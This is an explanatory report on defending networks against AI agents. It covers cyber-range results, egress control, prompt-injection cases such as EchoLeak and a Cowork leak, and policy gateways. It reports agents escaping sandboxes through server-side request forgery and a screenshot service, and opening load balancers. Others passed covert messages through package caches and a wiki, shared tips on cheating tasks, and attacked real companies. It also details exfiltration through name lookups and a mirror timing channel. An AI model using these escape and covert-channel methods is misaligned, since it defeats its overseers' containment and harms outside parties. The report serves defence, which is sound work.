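Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts for *Incalmo*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author at Anthropic. They based some on reports of real attacks, including the 2017 theft from the credit bureau Equifax. In that attack, intruders entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found passwords in plain text on one of the servers, used them to enter database servers, and copied data from 48 databases. In the graph, the flaw creates the arrow to the web servers, and the passwords create the arrow from there to the database servers.

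The researchers first let language models attack the networks through an ordinary command line. The best set-up, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and instructions written with an expert's help, captured a critical asset (a key host or important data) in only 3 of the 40 networks. The models wasted effort on irrelevant tasks and often got the commands wrong.

Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, in which the model chooses broad tasks, such as infecting a particular host, and specialised components carry them out. Other components track captured machines and maintain an attack graph, like the one described above, which the model can consult. With the same Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Even with the smaller Haiku 3.5, Incalmo succeeded in most of the networks. A model that fails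 with a plain command line may succeed with a better harness, so its failure is poor evidence that a network is safe from it.

Success in this study meant capturing any one critical asset, so Incalmo's result of 37 out of 40 doesn't mean it took over 37 entire networks. The attacks also relied on publicly known flaws, and the study's three measures of success don't cover whether a security team would have noticed the attacks.

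UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In a later round, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

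Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60% (Wilson interval). The trend across models is clearer, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completing the full simulation by the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards are not far behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far through the range as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46.

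The subnets in The Last Ones did not stop these agents, but AISI had deliberately built a chain of vulnerabilities through them. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since built a much harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the target.

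Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems belong to three separate Active Directory forests (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines. Each forest has its own administrators, so taking over one should not by itself give control of another. The range also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on its machines.

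The agents started on a machine with network access but no accounts in any forest. They had to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an intruder can often use this kind of hash in place of the password.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval again puts the true success rate at 76% or more.

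The agents received no guidance beyond the objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones, so the stronger controls made a difference to that model, but they didn't stop its successors, which arrived within months.

As a test of segmentation, however, Zero Energy had a serious fault. A router misconfiguration let agents forge connections that appeared to come from inside the range. Agents could use these to contact protected services and domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, without first taking over the hosts meant to block the way. Rules that rely on source addresses need routers that reject forged addresses.

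Other conditions favoured the attackers. Zorz notes that the range had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the underlying technology worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.

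A defended network would probably be harder to attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also did not successfully attack any target that the company describes as fully hardened. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two evaluators tested different systems and each used its own definition of hardened.

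| Test | Size | Goal | Result | Segmentation | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | 40 networks of 22–50 hosts | Any critical asset | 37 of 40 networks | Several subnets in multi-host attacks | Detection not part of the score |
| The Last Ones | About 20 hosts | All 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Four subnets with a planted route | None |
| Zero Energy | A small network | Research administrator's password hash | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Three forests, with one barrier open by mistake | Automatic protection software, no security team |

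None of these tests compared the same network with and without microsegmentation, so they don't measure how much it slows an agent down. But they give good reason to expect that a capable agent will find a route between subnets if one exists. Which connections the network permits therefore matters more than how many zones it has.

The low prices also help defenders. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code so that companies could test their own networks. For a few hundred dollars, the example company could run an agent on an isolated copy of its network, starting from the invoice agent's machine, and compare the machines it reached with the four on the list. This could reveal a forgotten rule or a misconfigured router that a review of the written policy would miss.

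## Outbound traffic and shared services

Microsegmentation would confine the invoice agent to four internal servers, but three of them can send traffic to the internet for it. The package mirror downloads libraries from public sites, the mail server exchanges email with outsiders, and the ticket system emails suppliers. The example company might mistakenly say that the agent has no internet access because the agent's machine sends nothing there directly.

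Egress control limits the connections a workload may open to the outside. Each firewall rule covers one connection at a time, so a firewall can block every direct connection and still leave a transitive path through another service, like the one OpenAI's agents found through Artifactory. An agent has no internet access only if the graph used to calculate its blast radius contains no chain of arrows from the agent to an outside machine. The arrows must represent more than takeovers, because data can escape whenever the agent makes a service send or request something whose content the agent chose.

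| What the agent uses | Its own link to the outside | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Downloads libraries | In the name of a library the agent requests |
| Mail server | Sends email | In a message, if the agent's account can send |
| Ticket system | Emails suppliers | In the text of a ticket |
| Order database | None | No route |
| Name server | Asks outside servers for addresses | In the name the agent looks up |
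| Language model | Runs at an outside provider | In a request made under someone else's account |

A review of the four rules would miss the name server and the link to the language model, because neither was among the agent's four servers.

### Mirrors, caches, name lookup and cloud interfaces

A package mirror usually fetches a library from a public site the first time someone asks for it. If an agent can choose the site, it can ask for a library whose name contains the data, and the site's owner can read the name in the request log. A mirror normally restricts the choice of site, but server-side request forgery, a common type of flaw, lets an attacker make a server send requests to any address they choose. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws of this type in Artifactory. An attacker can also use such flaws to reach internal services. OpenAI reports that on 12 June an agent made Artifactory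 send a request to its own internal interface, which replied as it would to a program on the same machine.

A web cache fetches pages for workloads and keeps copies. If it fetches pages live, each address an agent requests also sends a message out, even when the agent isn't allowed to submit anything. In July, OpenAI's agents packed a whole web page, including a script, into a very long address at a public testing service. A public screenshot service then opened the address, ran the script and returned a picture of the results, which the agents decoded.

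Name lookup is harder to remove, since nearly every program uses it. When the agent looks up a name, the company's name server queries the outside server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and read whatever the agent put in front of the domain name. One part of a name holds up to 63 characters, or about 39 bytes of data in a common encoding, so a 32-byte key fits in a single lookup. A name server that answers only for approved names closes this route.

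Cloud providers' interfaces cause two problems. Many customers' storage shares the same provider addresses, so a rule that lets the agent reach its company's storage may also let it reach an attacker's. The provider's control interface can also change the network itself. Agents used it on 19 July to open the public entry points in OpenAI's cloud by creating load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines.

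### Data leaving through approved domains

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if for the human reader so that Microsoft's filter doesn't recognise them. When the employee later asks Copilot about something related, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes an image link whose address contains confidential text from the documents. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text out in the request.

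Microsoft had restricted the domains from which the browser could load images. But one approved address belonged to its own Teams service and would fetch other addresses on request, so the confidential text went through Teams to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said the attack had affected no customers, so EchoLeak shows that such an attack is possible but not how often criminals use such routes. A firewall around the model's own servers can miss this kind of leak, because the data left from the employee's browser.

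A similar leak affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork's list of approved domains had to include Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. An outsider reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved domain.

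Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on its list of approved domains as a grant of capabilities, since approving a domain approves everything a visitor can do there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. To fix the problem, it added a second proxy that passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the machine might therefore be able to get around it.

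Egress control can stop attacks that get past other defences. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed them in 24 of 25 repeats. Its defences check for instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, but these instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable protection was to block the outgoing request and keep the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

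### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to someone else's service program and wants to be sure the program doesn't pass it to anyone else. Lampson listed ways the program could still leak the data. It could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or hide it in the bill for its services. If the system stops one program from opening a file while another is writing to it, the service could open and close a file in a pattern, and an accomplice could read the pattern bit by bit by repeatedly trying to open the same file. The service could also vary how heavily it used the computer and let the accomplice measure the slowdown.

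Under one of Lampson's rules, if a confined program calls another program that isn't trusted, that program must be confined too. If a package server has its own internet connection, letting a sandboxed agent call it satisfies this rule only if the server can be trusted to refuse every improper request.

Later US defence standards used the term *covert storage channel* for a route, not intended for communication, on which one program changes something stored and another detects the change. If agent A can put a service into either of two states, and agent B can tell which state it is in, A can send B one bit, and can send any message by repeating this. If B can distinguish *n* states, A sends log₂ *n* bits at a time.

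The example company's mirror works as such a channel even if agents can only download. Two agents agree on a list of 256 rarely used libraries that the mirror doesn't yet hold, one for each bit of a 256-bit key. To send the key, the first agent requests the libraries whose bits are 1 and skips the rest. The second agent then requests all 256 and times the replies. A fast reply means the mirror already had the library, so the bit is 1. The mirror now holds all 256 libraries, so the agents need a different list for the next key, but there are plenty of libraries to choose from.

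Any service that two agents can both affect and observe can carry messages between them. Removing permission to upload files narrows this channel but doesn't close it, as OpenAI found in July when its agents switched from files to directory names. The risk from a narrow channel depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a minute, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four hours, while a 731 MB file like the one the agents took from Hugging Face would take over 11,000 years.

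Agents can also find such channels without planning to. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that some agents had written notes into shared systems as a memory aid or a test. Other agents came across the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began to collaborate. In one of the runs that produced the main model behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

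Public websites work the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki in May as a message board for tips on cheating in their tasks. They had permission only to read the web, but according to a news report carried by Euronext, they exploited older wikis and similar sites that accept edits through unusual commands. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though much of that was unconfirmed and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. In a statement that Willison quotes, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since confirmed that OpenAI's agents edited its sites.

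Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison also quotes, sees the ingredients of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) in the package cache, because messages there changed what other agents did. At ordinary companies, email, chat and shared documents could carry such messages between agents. The example company's ticket system is an obvious route if agents from several departments read each other's tickets.

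### Tests that reached real companies

Sometimes an agent doesn't need a transitive path, because a direct connection is open and nobody has checked. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems this way during tests run by Irregular. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured Irregular test. The models had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one scenario its engineers had unknowingly given the fictional company the name of a real, little-known domain. The instructions listed internal addresses for the target, and the models stayed inside the test environment in nearly all runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

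Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

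Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the attacks at the time. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found six runs among 141,006 in which a model had attacked real systems. Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of transcripts from such tests. A random 1% sample would have missed all six runs about 94% of the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either, although PyPI's automatic checks had removed the package.

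Even this search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Outbound traffic would have been easier to monitor. Irregular says that monitoring its tests is hard because the logs are full of attacks that are part of the tests. But if an environment is meant to have no internet connection, any traffic leaving it is a fault, and nobody has to judge what the model intended.

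Google's and Meta's incidents became public through the press. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes. Google knew in July but announced nothing until the newspaper asked. It said the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta confirmed its incident in August after The Information, a technology news site, reported it. In a statement printed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and said it was investigating. ComplexDiscovery noted that month that Meta had released no full incident report and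 had not confirmed a claim that its model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the other company's internal environment.

Anthropic has published the most about its changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its riskier internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to adopt these rules:

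- Tests run without internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model, and its access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere.

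Irregular's repairs are the best documented for the Meta and Google tests. The company disabled the faulty scenario, expanded its manual review, and plans to recheck fictional names before each run because someone may register a matching domain at any time.

A configuration check would have caught Irregular's fault, because a single attempt to open an outside page would have succeeded. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same check because it blocked direct connections. Having the model attempt an escape is a better test for transitive paths, but the model may not find every route in the time available.

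### OpenAI's redesign

In its first repairs, on 20 July, OpenAI removed the Artifactory repository, deleted the private links between its research containers and WebCache, stopped anyone from creating load balancers open to the internet, and required every container workload to run in a small virtual machine. Its August report describes a permanent design based on the assumption that an attacker may take over any one workload, service or host.

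The design blocks all outbound connections by default until someone approves the destination. Anthropic says its computing clusters also block outbound traffic by default. This rule breaks any job that needs a destination nobody has approved, and staff have to handle requests for exceptions. But it can also save work. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that denies network access and limits where the agent can write, users saw 84% fewer permission requests because the agent could do more without asking.

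OpenAI's approved destinations form an allowlist. Cowork's leak shows that every approved domain that accepts uploads needs a further check on whose account receives the data. That check usually means decrypting the traffic in a proxy, which takes computing time and adds another piece of software that can be attacked. Anthropic found that its standard virtual machines and sandboxes had held up well, but the proxy it had written itself had failed.

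High-risk workloads at OpenAI are not allowed direct or transitive internet access. If a task needs web content, they can use only a service that provides cached pages. Other research workloads can have pages fetched live, but only case by case. The difference matters because a live fetch sends the page's address to an outside server, while a cache lookup does not.

The example company could treat its package mirror in a similar way. Staff would choose the libraries in advance, load them onto the mirror, and disconnect it from the internet. Agents could then download files from the mirror but couldn't add files or make it fetch any. The drawback is that agents would have to wait for staff to load new libraries and security fixes.

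A company that can't accept the delay could give each agent or department its own mirror, usually called a per-tenant mirror. Tenants then can't read each other's traces, and a tampered package harms only the tenant that planted it. If the mirror holds 500 GB, separate copies for 20 departments take 10 TB. A fixed shared store with a small private cache for each tenant would need much less storage and leave only Lampson's slowdown channel between tenants. The company could narrow that channel by limiting each tenant's request rate.

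OpenAI is also putting two layers of network control around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Recent tests support having a second layer. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a tester's finding that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to "remove all doubt" that it could. But a second layer adds no protection on a route that both layers allow, as happened in July when OpenAI's sandbox and outer network block both allowed traffic to Artifactory.

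The last part of the design prevents workloads from changing their own boundaries. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening a new route out. A company has to keep the credentials for editing network rules away from any machine an agent might take over. When a job fails at night, the company's engineers must then ask whoever holds those credentials to open a connection.

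OpenAI's report describes several of these measures as still under way and gives no test results for the finished design. The service with cached pages is still shared, so agents could again use it to pass messages if one agent's requests can change what another finds there. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services, and is developing tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly. Those attacks should include an attempt to pass a message between two agents that are supposed to be separate, because testing only for internet access would not reveal that problem.

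### Agents that need the web

Many useful agents can't work from saved pages. A purchasing agent needs today's prices, and a programmer's agent needs documentation published last week. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is also sometimes essential for security tests, because real attackers use the internet.

Limiting the amount of traffic doesn't solve this. Suppose the example company let an agent load 1,000 pages a day, with addresses of up to 2,000 characters. At six bits per character, each address could carry 1,500 bytes, so the agent could send out 1.5 MB a day. If an order is 250 bytes, that is enough for all 6,000 orders in the database. With a tighter limit, sending all the orders would take longer, but the agent could still send a password in a single address.

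The company can instead separate web access from confidential data. One agent browses the web but has no credentials and no route to internal systems. It returns its findings in a fixed form, such as a supplier, a product and a price, to a second agent that can read orders but can't reach the web. The second agent never sees the original pages, and the fixed form leaves little space for instructions planted in them. Anthropic describes this benefit but warns that it disappears if the second agent trusts the findings just because they came from another agent. A program between the agents should check that the price is a number and the product is one the company buys.

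Separating the agents works only if data doesn't flow from the second back to the first. If the second agent can write its own search requests, it can include order details in one, and the first agent will send them outside the company. The company could restrict requests to product codes from its catalogue, but this would make the agents less flexible. For open-ended research that touches confidential material, a person may have to approve what goes out, or the company may have to accept some risk of a leak.

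Keeping secrets from a browsing agent also does not protect the websites it visits. In October 2026, Willison quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Blocking form submissions would prevent some of this, but it would not have stopped agents from editing the wikis that accepted edits through ordinary page requests. An agent with live access to the whole web can affect other people's systems, and the operator can reduce that risk at the network level only by letting the agent reach fewer sites.

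## Checking each action an agent takes

Even on a well-segmented network, the invoice agent keeps its connection to the order database because it needs one to check invoices. It can use that connection to read order 4417, or to read all 6,000 orders one after another. In both cases the requests come from the same machine under the same identity, so the connection rules and the login allow both. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces a guide for companies deploying agents, warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

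A token that covers only one supplier's orders would narrow this gap, but it couldn't limit how many tickets the agent opens or what it writes in them. Per-action authorisation makes a policy decision about every tool call and message, based on its content as well as its sender. The policy enforcement point is usually either a gateway, which is a program that all the agents' calls must pass through, or a sidecar, which is a copy of such a program next to each agent. It can allow an action, deny it, or redact it by removing some of the content before passing it on.

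### One call through a gateway

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, puts a gateway between agents and their tools. At the example company, a lookup of order 4417 could go like this:

1. The harness sends the model's tool request to the gateway instead of the database.
2. The gateway writes a decision request with the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some facts about the session, such as which supplier's invoice the agent is processing.
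3. A policy engine, acting as the decision point, compares the request with its rules. The agent may read orders, order 4417 belongs to that supplier, and the agent is below its daily limit, so the engine allows the call.
4. The gateway queries the database and returns the order. It can first strip out markup that attackers use to smuggle in instructions.
5. The gateway logs the call and the decision.

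If a sentence planted in the invoice caused the model to issue a call for another supplier's orders, the engine would deny the call at step 3. If the model wrote a competitor's price into a ticket, the gateway could remove any amount that appeared in neither the invoice nor order 4417.

These checks don't work if the agent can go around the gateway. The database should therefore accept the agent's queries only through the gateway, and the gateway should hold the database password.

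The policy must also be out of the agent's reach, because otherwise whoever controls the agent could edit or ignore it. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) model their approach on Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller sets the rules and simple switches enforce them. In their version, a control plane that agents can't reach sends rules to the sidecars. They argue that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, since an attacker who manipulates the agent also manipulates its blocking.

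The facts used to make each decision need the same protection, so the gateway should query the mail server, rather than the agent, to determine which supplier's invoice is open.

### Fixed rules and judgements about context

A fixed rule can limit which resource an agent uses, what it does there, how large the effect is and how often it happens. The invoice agent could have these rules:

| Limit on | Rule |
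|---|---|
| Resource | Only orders placed with the supplier whose invoice is open |
| Operation | Read orders and open tickets, but change and delete nothing |
| Amount | A person reviews any difference above $10,000 |
| Rate | At most 250 orders and 50 tickets a day |

Even without the first rule, the rate limit would stretch a theft of all 6,000 orders over 24 days.

Rules like these are easiest to apply when the tools are narrow. A policy engine can easily check a call to a tool that takes an order number. If the tool instead runs any database query the model writes, the engine has to work out which orders the query would return.

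Other decisions depend on why the agent is sharing something and with whom. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical information, which a health application may receive but a restaurant-booking service should not. They use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by the roles of its sender and recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context. Tran and colleagues want the sidecar to check at every step that the flow follows these norms, using labels attached to the data.

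If the labels are reliable, fixed rules can again do much of this checking. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to judge the content. A company can avoid some of these judgements by limiting what the agent can write. If a ticket were a form with an order number and two amounts, the invoice agent would have little room to include a competitor's prices. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes letters to suppliers, because it needs free text.

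### Three designs and their tests

Tran and colleagues combine both kinds of decision. A classifier sends clear cases to a rule engine and the rest to a "semantic engine", which evaluates them using the task, the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. The semantic engine can also change a request or pass it to a person. They report no evaluation and present the design as a starting point for research. Letting each agent declare its own role and trust level when it starts looks risky, because the control plane derives the agent's permissions from them. A company would have to check that declaration against the agent's workload identity, or a compromised agent could claim a higher role.

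Tallam, who works at the software vendor Kamiwaza, puts all decisions in a "reasoning plane" and uses four other planes, for the network, identities, machines and data, to carry them out. Despite its name, the reasoning plane follows deterministic rules. It keeps a record of what the agent has done in a session and can intervene at seven points, from planning to logging. Besides allowing or denying an action, it can pause it, defer it, roll it back, modify its arguments, narrow the agent's permissions or ask a person.

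Tallam tested the core of the policy engine with simulated agents and enforcement. The core computed the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegator lacked. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, depending on the chain's length. These results show that the code follows the design, but Tallam did not test it with live agents. Few agent programs currently let an outside component inspect a plan before the first tool call, so most companies could use only some of the seven points.

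Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, make language models the policy decision point. Three core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and a denial from any of them is final. If none denies the request, up to five supporting agents examine matters such as the state of the device and the data policy. Each agent gives a trust score *s* and its confidence *c* in that score, both between 0 and 1. The system then computes a weighted average over all the agents it consulted:

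T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

It grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, which is 0.85 for the classified network in their example. Because T is an average, a request can pass even if one supporting agent strongly doubts it. With four equally confident agents, for example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.4 give exactly 0.85.

Roy and colleagues built a simulated military network and wrote 160 access requests, half of which the system should have denied. All the agents ran on one copy of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The agents decided 95% of the requests correctly, but allowed 3 of the 80 bad requests and denied 5 of the 80 good ones. A simple program that applied the same policies as if-then rules made no mistakes. On one sample request, the program took 0.7 milliseconds, while the core agents took about 46 seconds. A request that also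 went to the supporting agents took 134 seconds.

Roy and colleagues argue that models can still be worthwhile because they can explain their decisions and respond to attacks that no rule covers. Their accuracy test is good evidence for using rules wherever rules can express the policy. It doesn't show how well models judge other cases, because the bad requests had faults that a rule could name, such as an outdated patch or a failed second-factor check.

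| Design | What decides | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Rules for clear cases, context judgements for others | None | None |
| Tallam | Deterministic rules with a memory of the session | Simulated agents and enforcement | Correct permissions in 5,000 of 5,000 chains |
| Roy and colleagues | Language models and a trust formula | 160 synthetic requests | 152 correct, against 160 for plain rules |

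Tallam also cites a result for CaMeL, a related defence that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden flows. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Many companies would accept that loss for an agent that handles confidential data.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) also uses real models to evaluate a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. It gives 15 models eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counts an attempt if a model makes the dangerous call even once. The gateway part of the test assumes the caller is not the owner, so it does not measure the harder case where an authorised user's own agent makes a harmful call.

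### Guidance from governments and Anthropic

The most complete government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States (CISA and the NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires, and checking every request at runtime through a central policy decision point.

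They warn in particular about stale "allow" decisions, which a system made earlier and never rechecked. In one of their invented scenarios, a support agent gets broad access at start-up to look up customers' accounts. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. The agent still relies on its old authorisations and can now invoke sensitive account functions. In another scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's machines. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If the agent had been able only to install approved patches, it could not have deleted the logs.

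NIST, whose own work on agent identity is unfinished, did not co-author this guidance, but the agencies refer readers to its SP 800-207.

Anthropic's framework, published on 27 May, has three tiers, and a company chooses one according to its maturity and tolerance for risk. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a vendor's summary, describes the tiers as basic controls, enterprise-grade controls, and controls for the highest-stakes environments. The framework also includes an eight-phase plan that covers identity, access, sandboxing, and controls on inputs, outputs and memory.

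Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells agents, and the announcement ends by inviting readers to use Claude Security, one of its products. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique by an author of a book on cybersecurity strategy, calls the guide "a commercial" because it has no named authors and no sources. This is a good reason to want independent evidence for the guide's recommendations, although many of them match the agencies' advice. The agencies don't report measurements of how well their controls work either.

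Both documents build on zero trust and call for cryptographic identities and narrow permissions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, written for security chiefs, uses the term "least agency" for granting an agent the narrowest capability that completes the task. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production.

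The agencies and Anthropic's guide differ mainly on which jobs agents should do at all. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended starting with lower-risk uses in a notice on 24 July. It repeated its warning about sensitive tasks on 11 August, after an incident involving an agent (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Anthropic's guide includes compliance advice for healthcare, finance and government, where sensitive data is hard to avoid. The agencies' advice may or may not rule out the invoice agent, which pays nobody but reads confidential prices. For an agent that could pay invoices, the agencies' caution is better supported, because no published test shows that the recommended controls would make it safe.

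The agencies suggest giving an agent more access and autonomy in stages, as operators learn its limits. This doesn't fit easily with treating agents as untrusted insiders, but it is a sensible way to find faulty settings before they do much damage. A company should repeat the early stages when it changes the model, and each request should still need its own permission, even after a long clean record.

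### Human approval

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would be harmful, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. An approval rule might have stopped Amazon's Kiro from deleting an environment without a second person's approval.

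*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), from the vendor SuperAgentX, describes a policy engine that returns its decision together with obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. When approval is required, the gateway could hold the action until someone approves it.

Asking a reviewer to approve every call would defeat the purpose. If the invoice agent makes 1,000 calls a day and a careful review takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer would see a bad one about every ten days, after thousands of harmless ones, and would probably have stopped reading closely by then. If the gateway passed on only 2% of the calls, the 20 reviews would take an hour, but its rules would have to choose the right 2%.

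Tallam suggests keeping the number of approval requests within a range rather than as low as possible, since very few requests may mean that dangerous actions are going through unchecked. One useful way to decide which actions need approval is by whether anyone can undo them. Payments need approval more than tickets do, because staff may never recover a mistaken payment but can close a mistaken ticket.

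Tallam shares NIST's worry about automatic approvals and attributes them to requests without enough context, though the paper doesn't measure how often they happen. The gateway should therefore show the reviewer the actual recipient, amount and data, taken from the call itself, because a summary written by the agent could leave out the dangerous part. The approval should cover only that exact call, so the agent can't change the amount afterwards.

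### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that would each pass a check. Tallam's example is an agent that reads a confidential message and later sends an email outside the company. A gateway that keeps no record of earlier actions would allow both, while Tallam's engine records the first and narrows the agent's permissions before the second.

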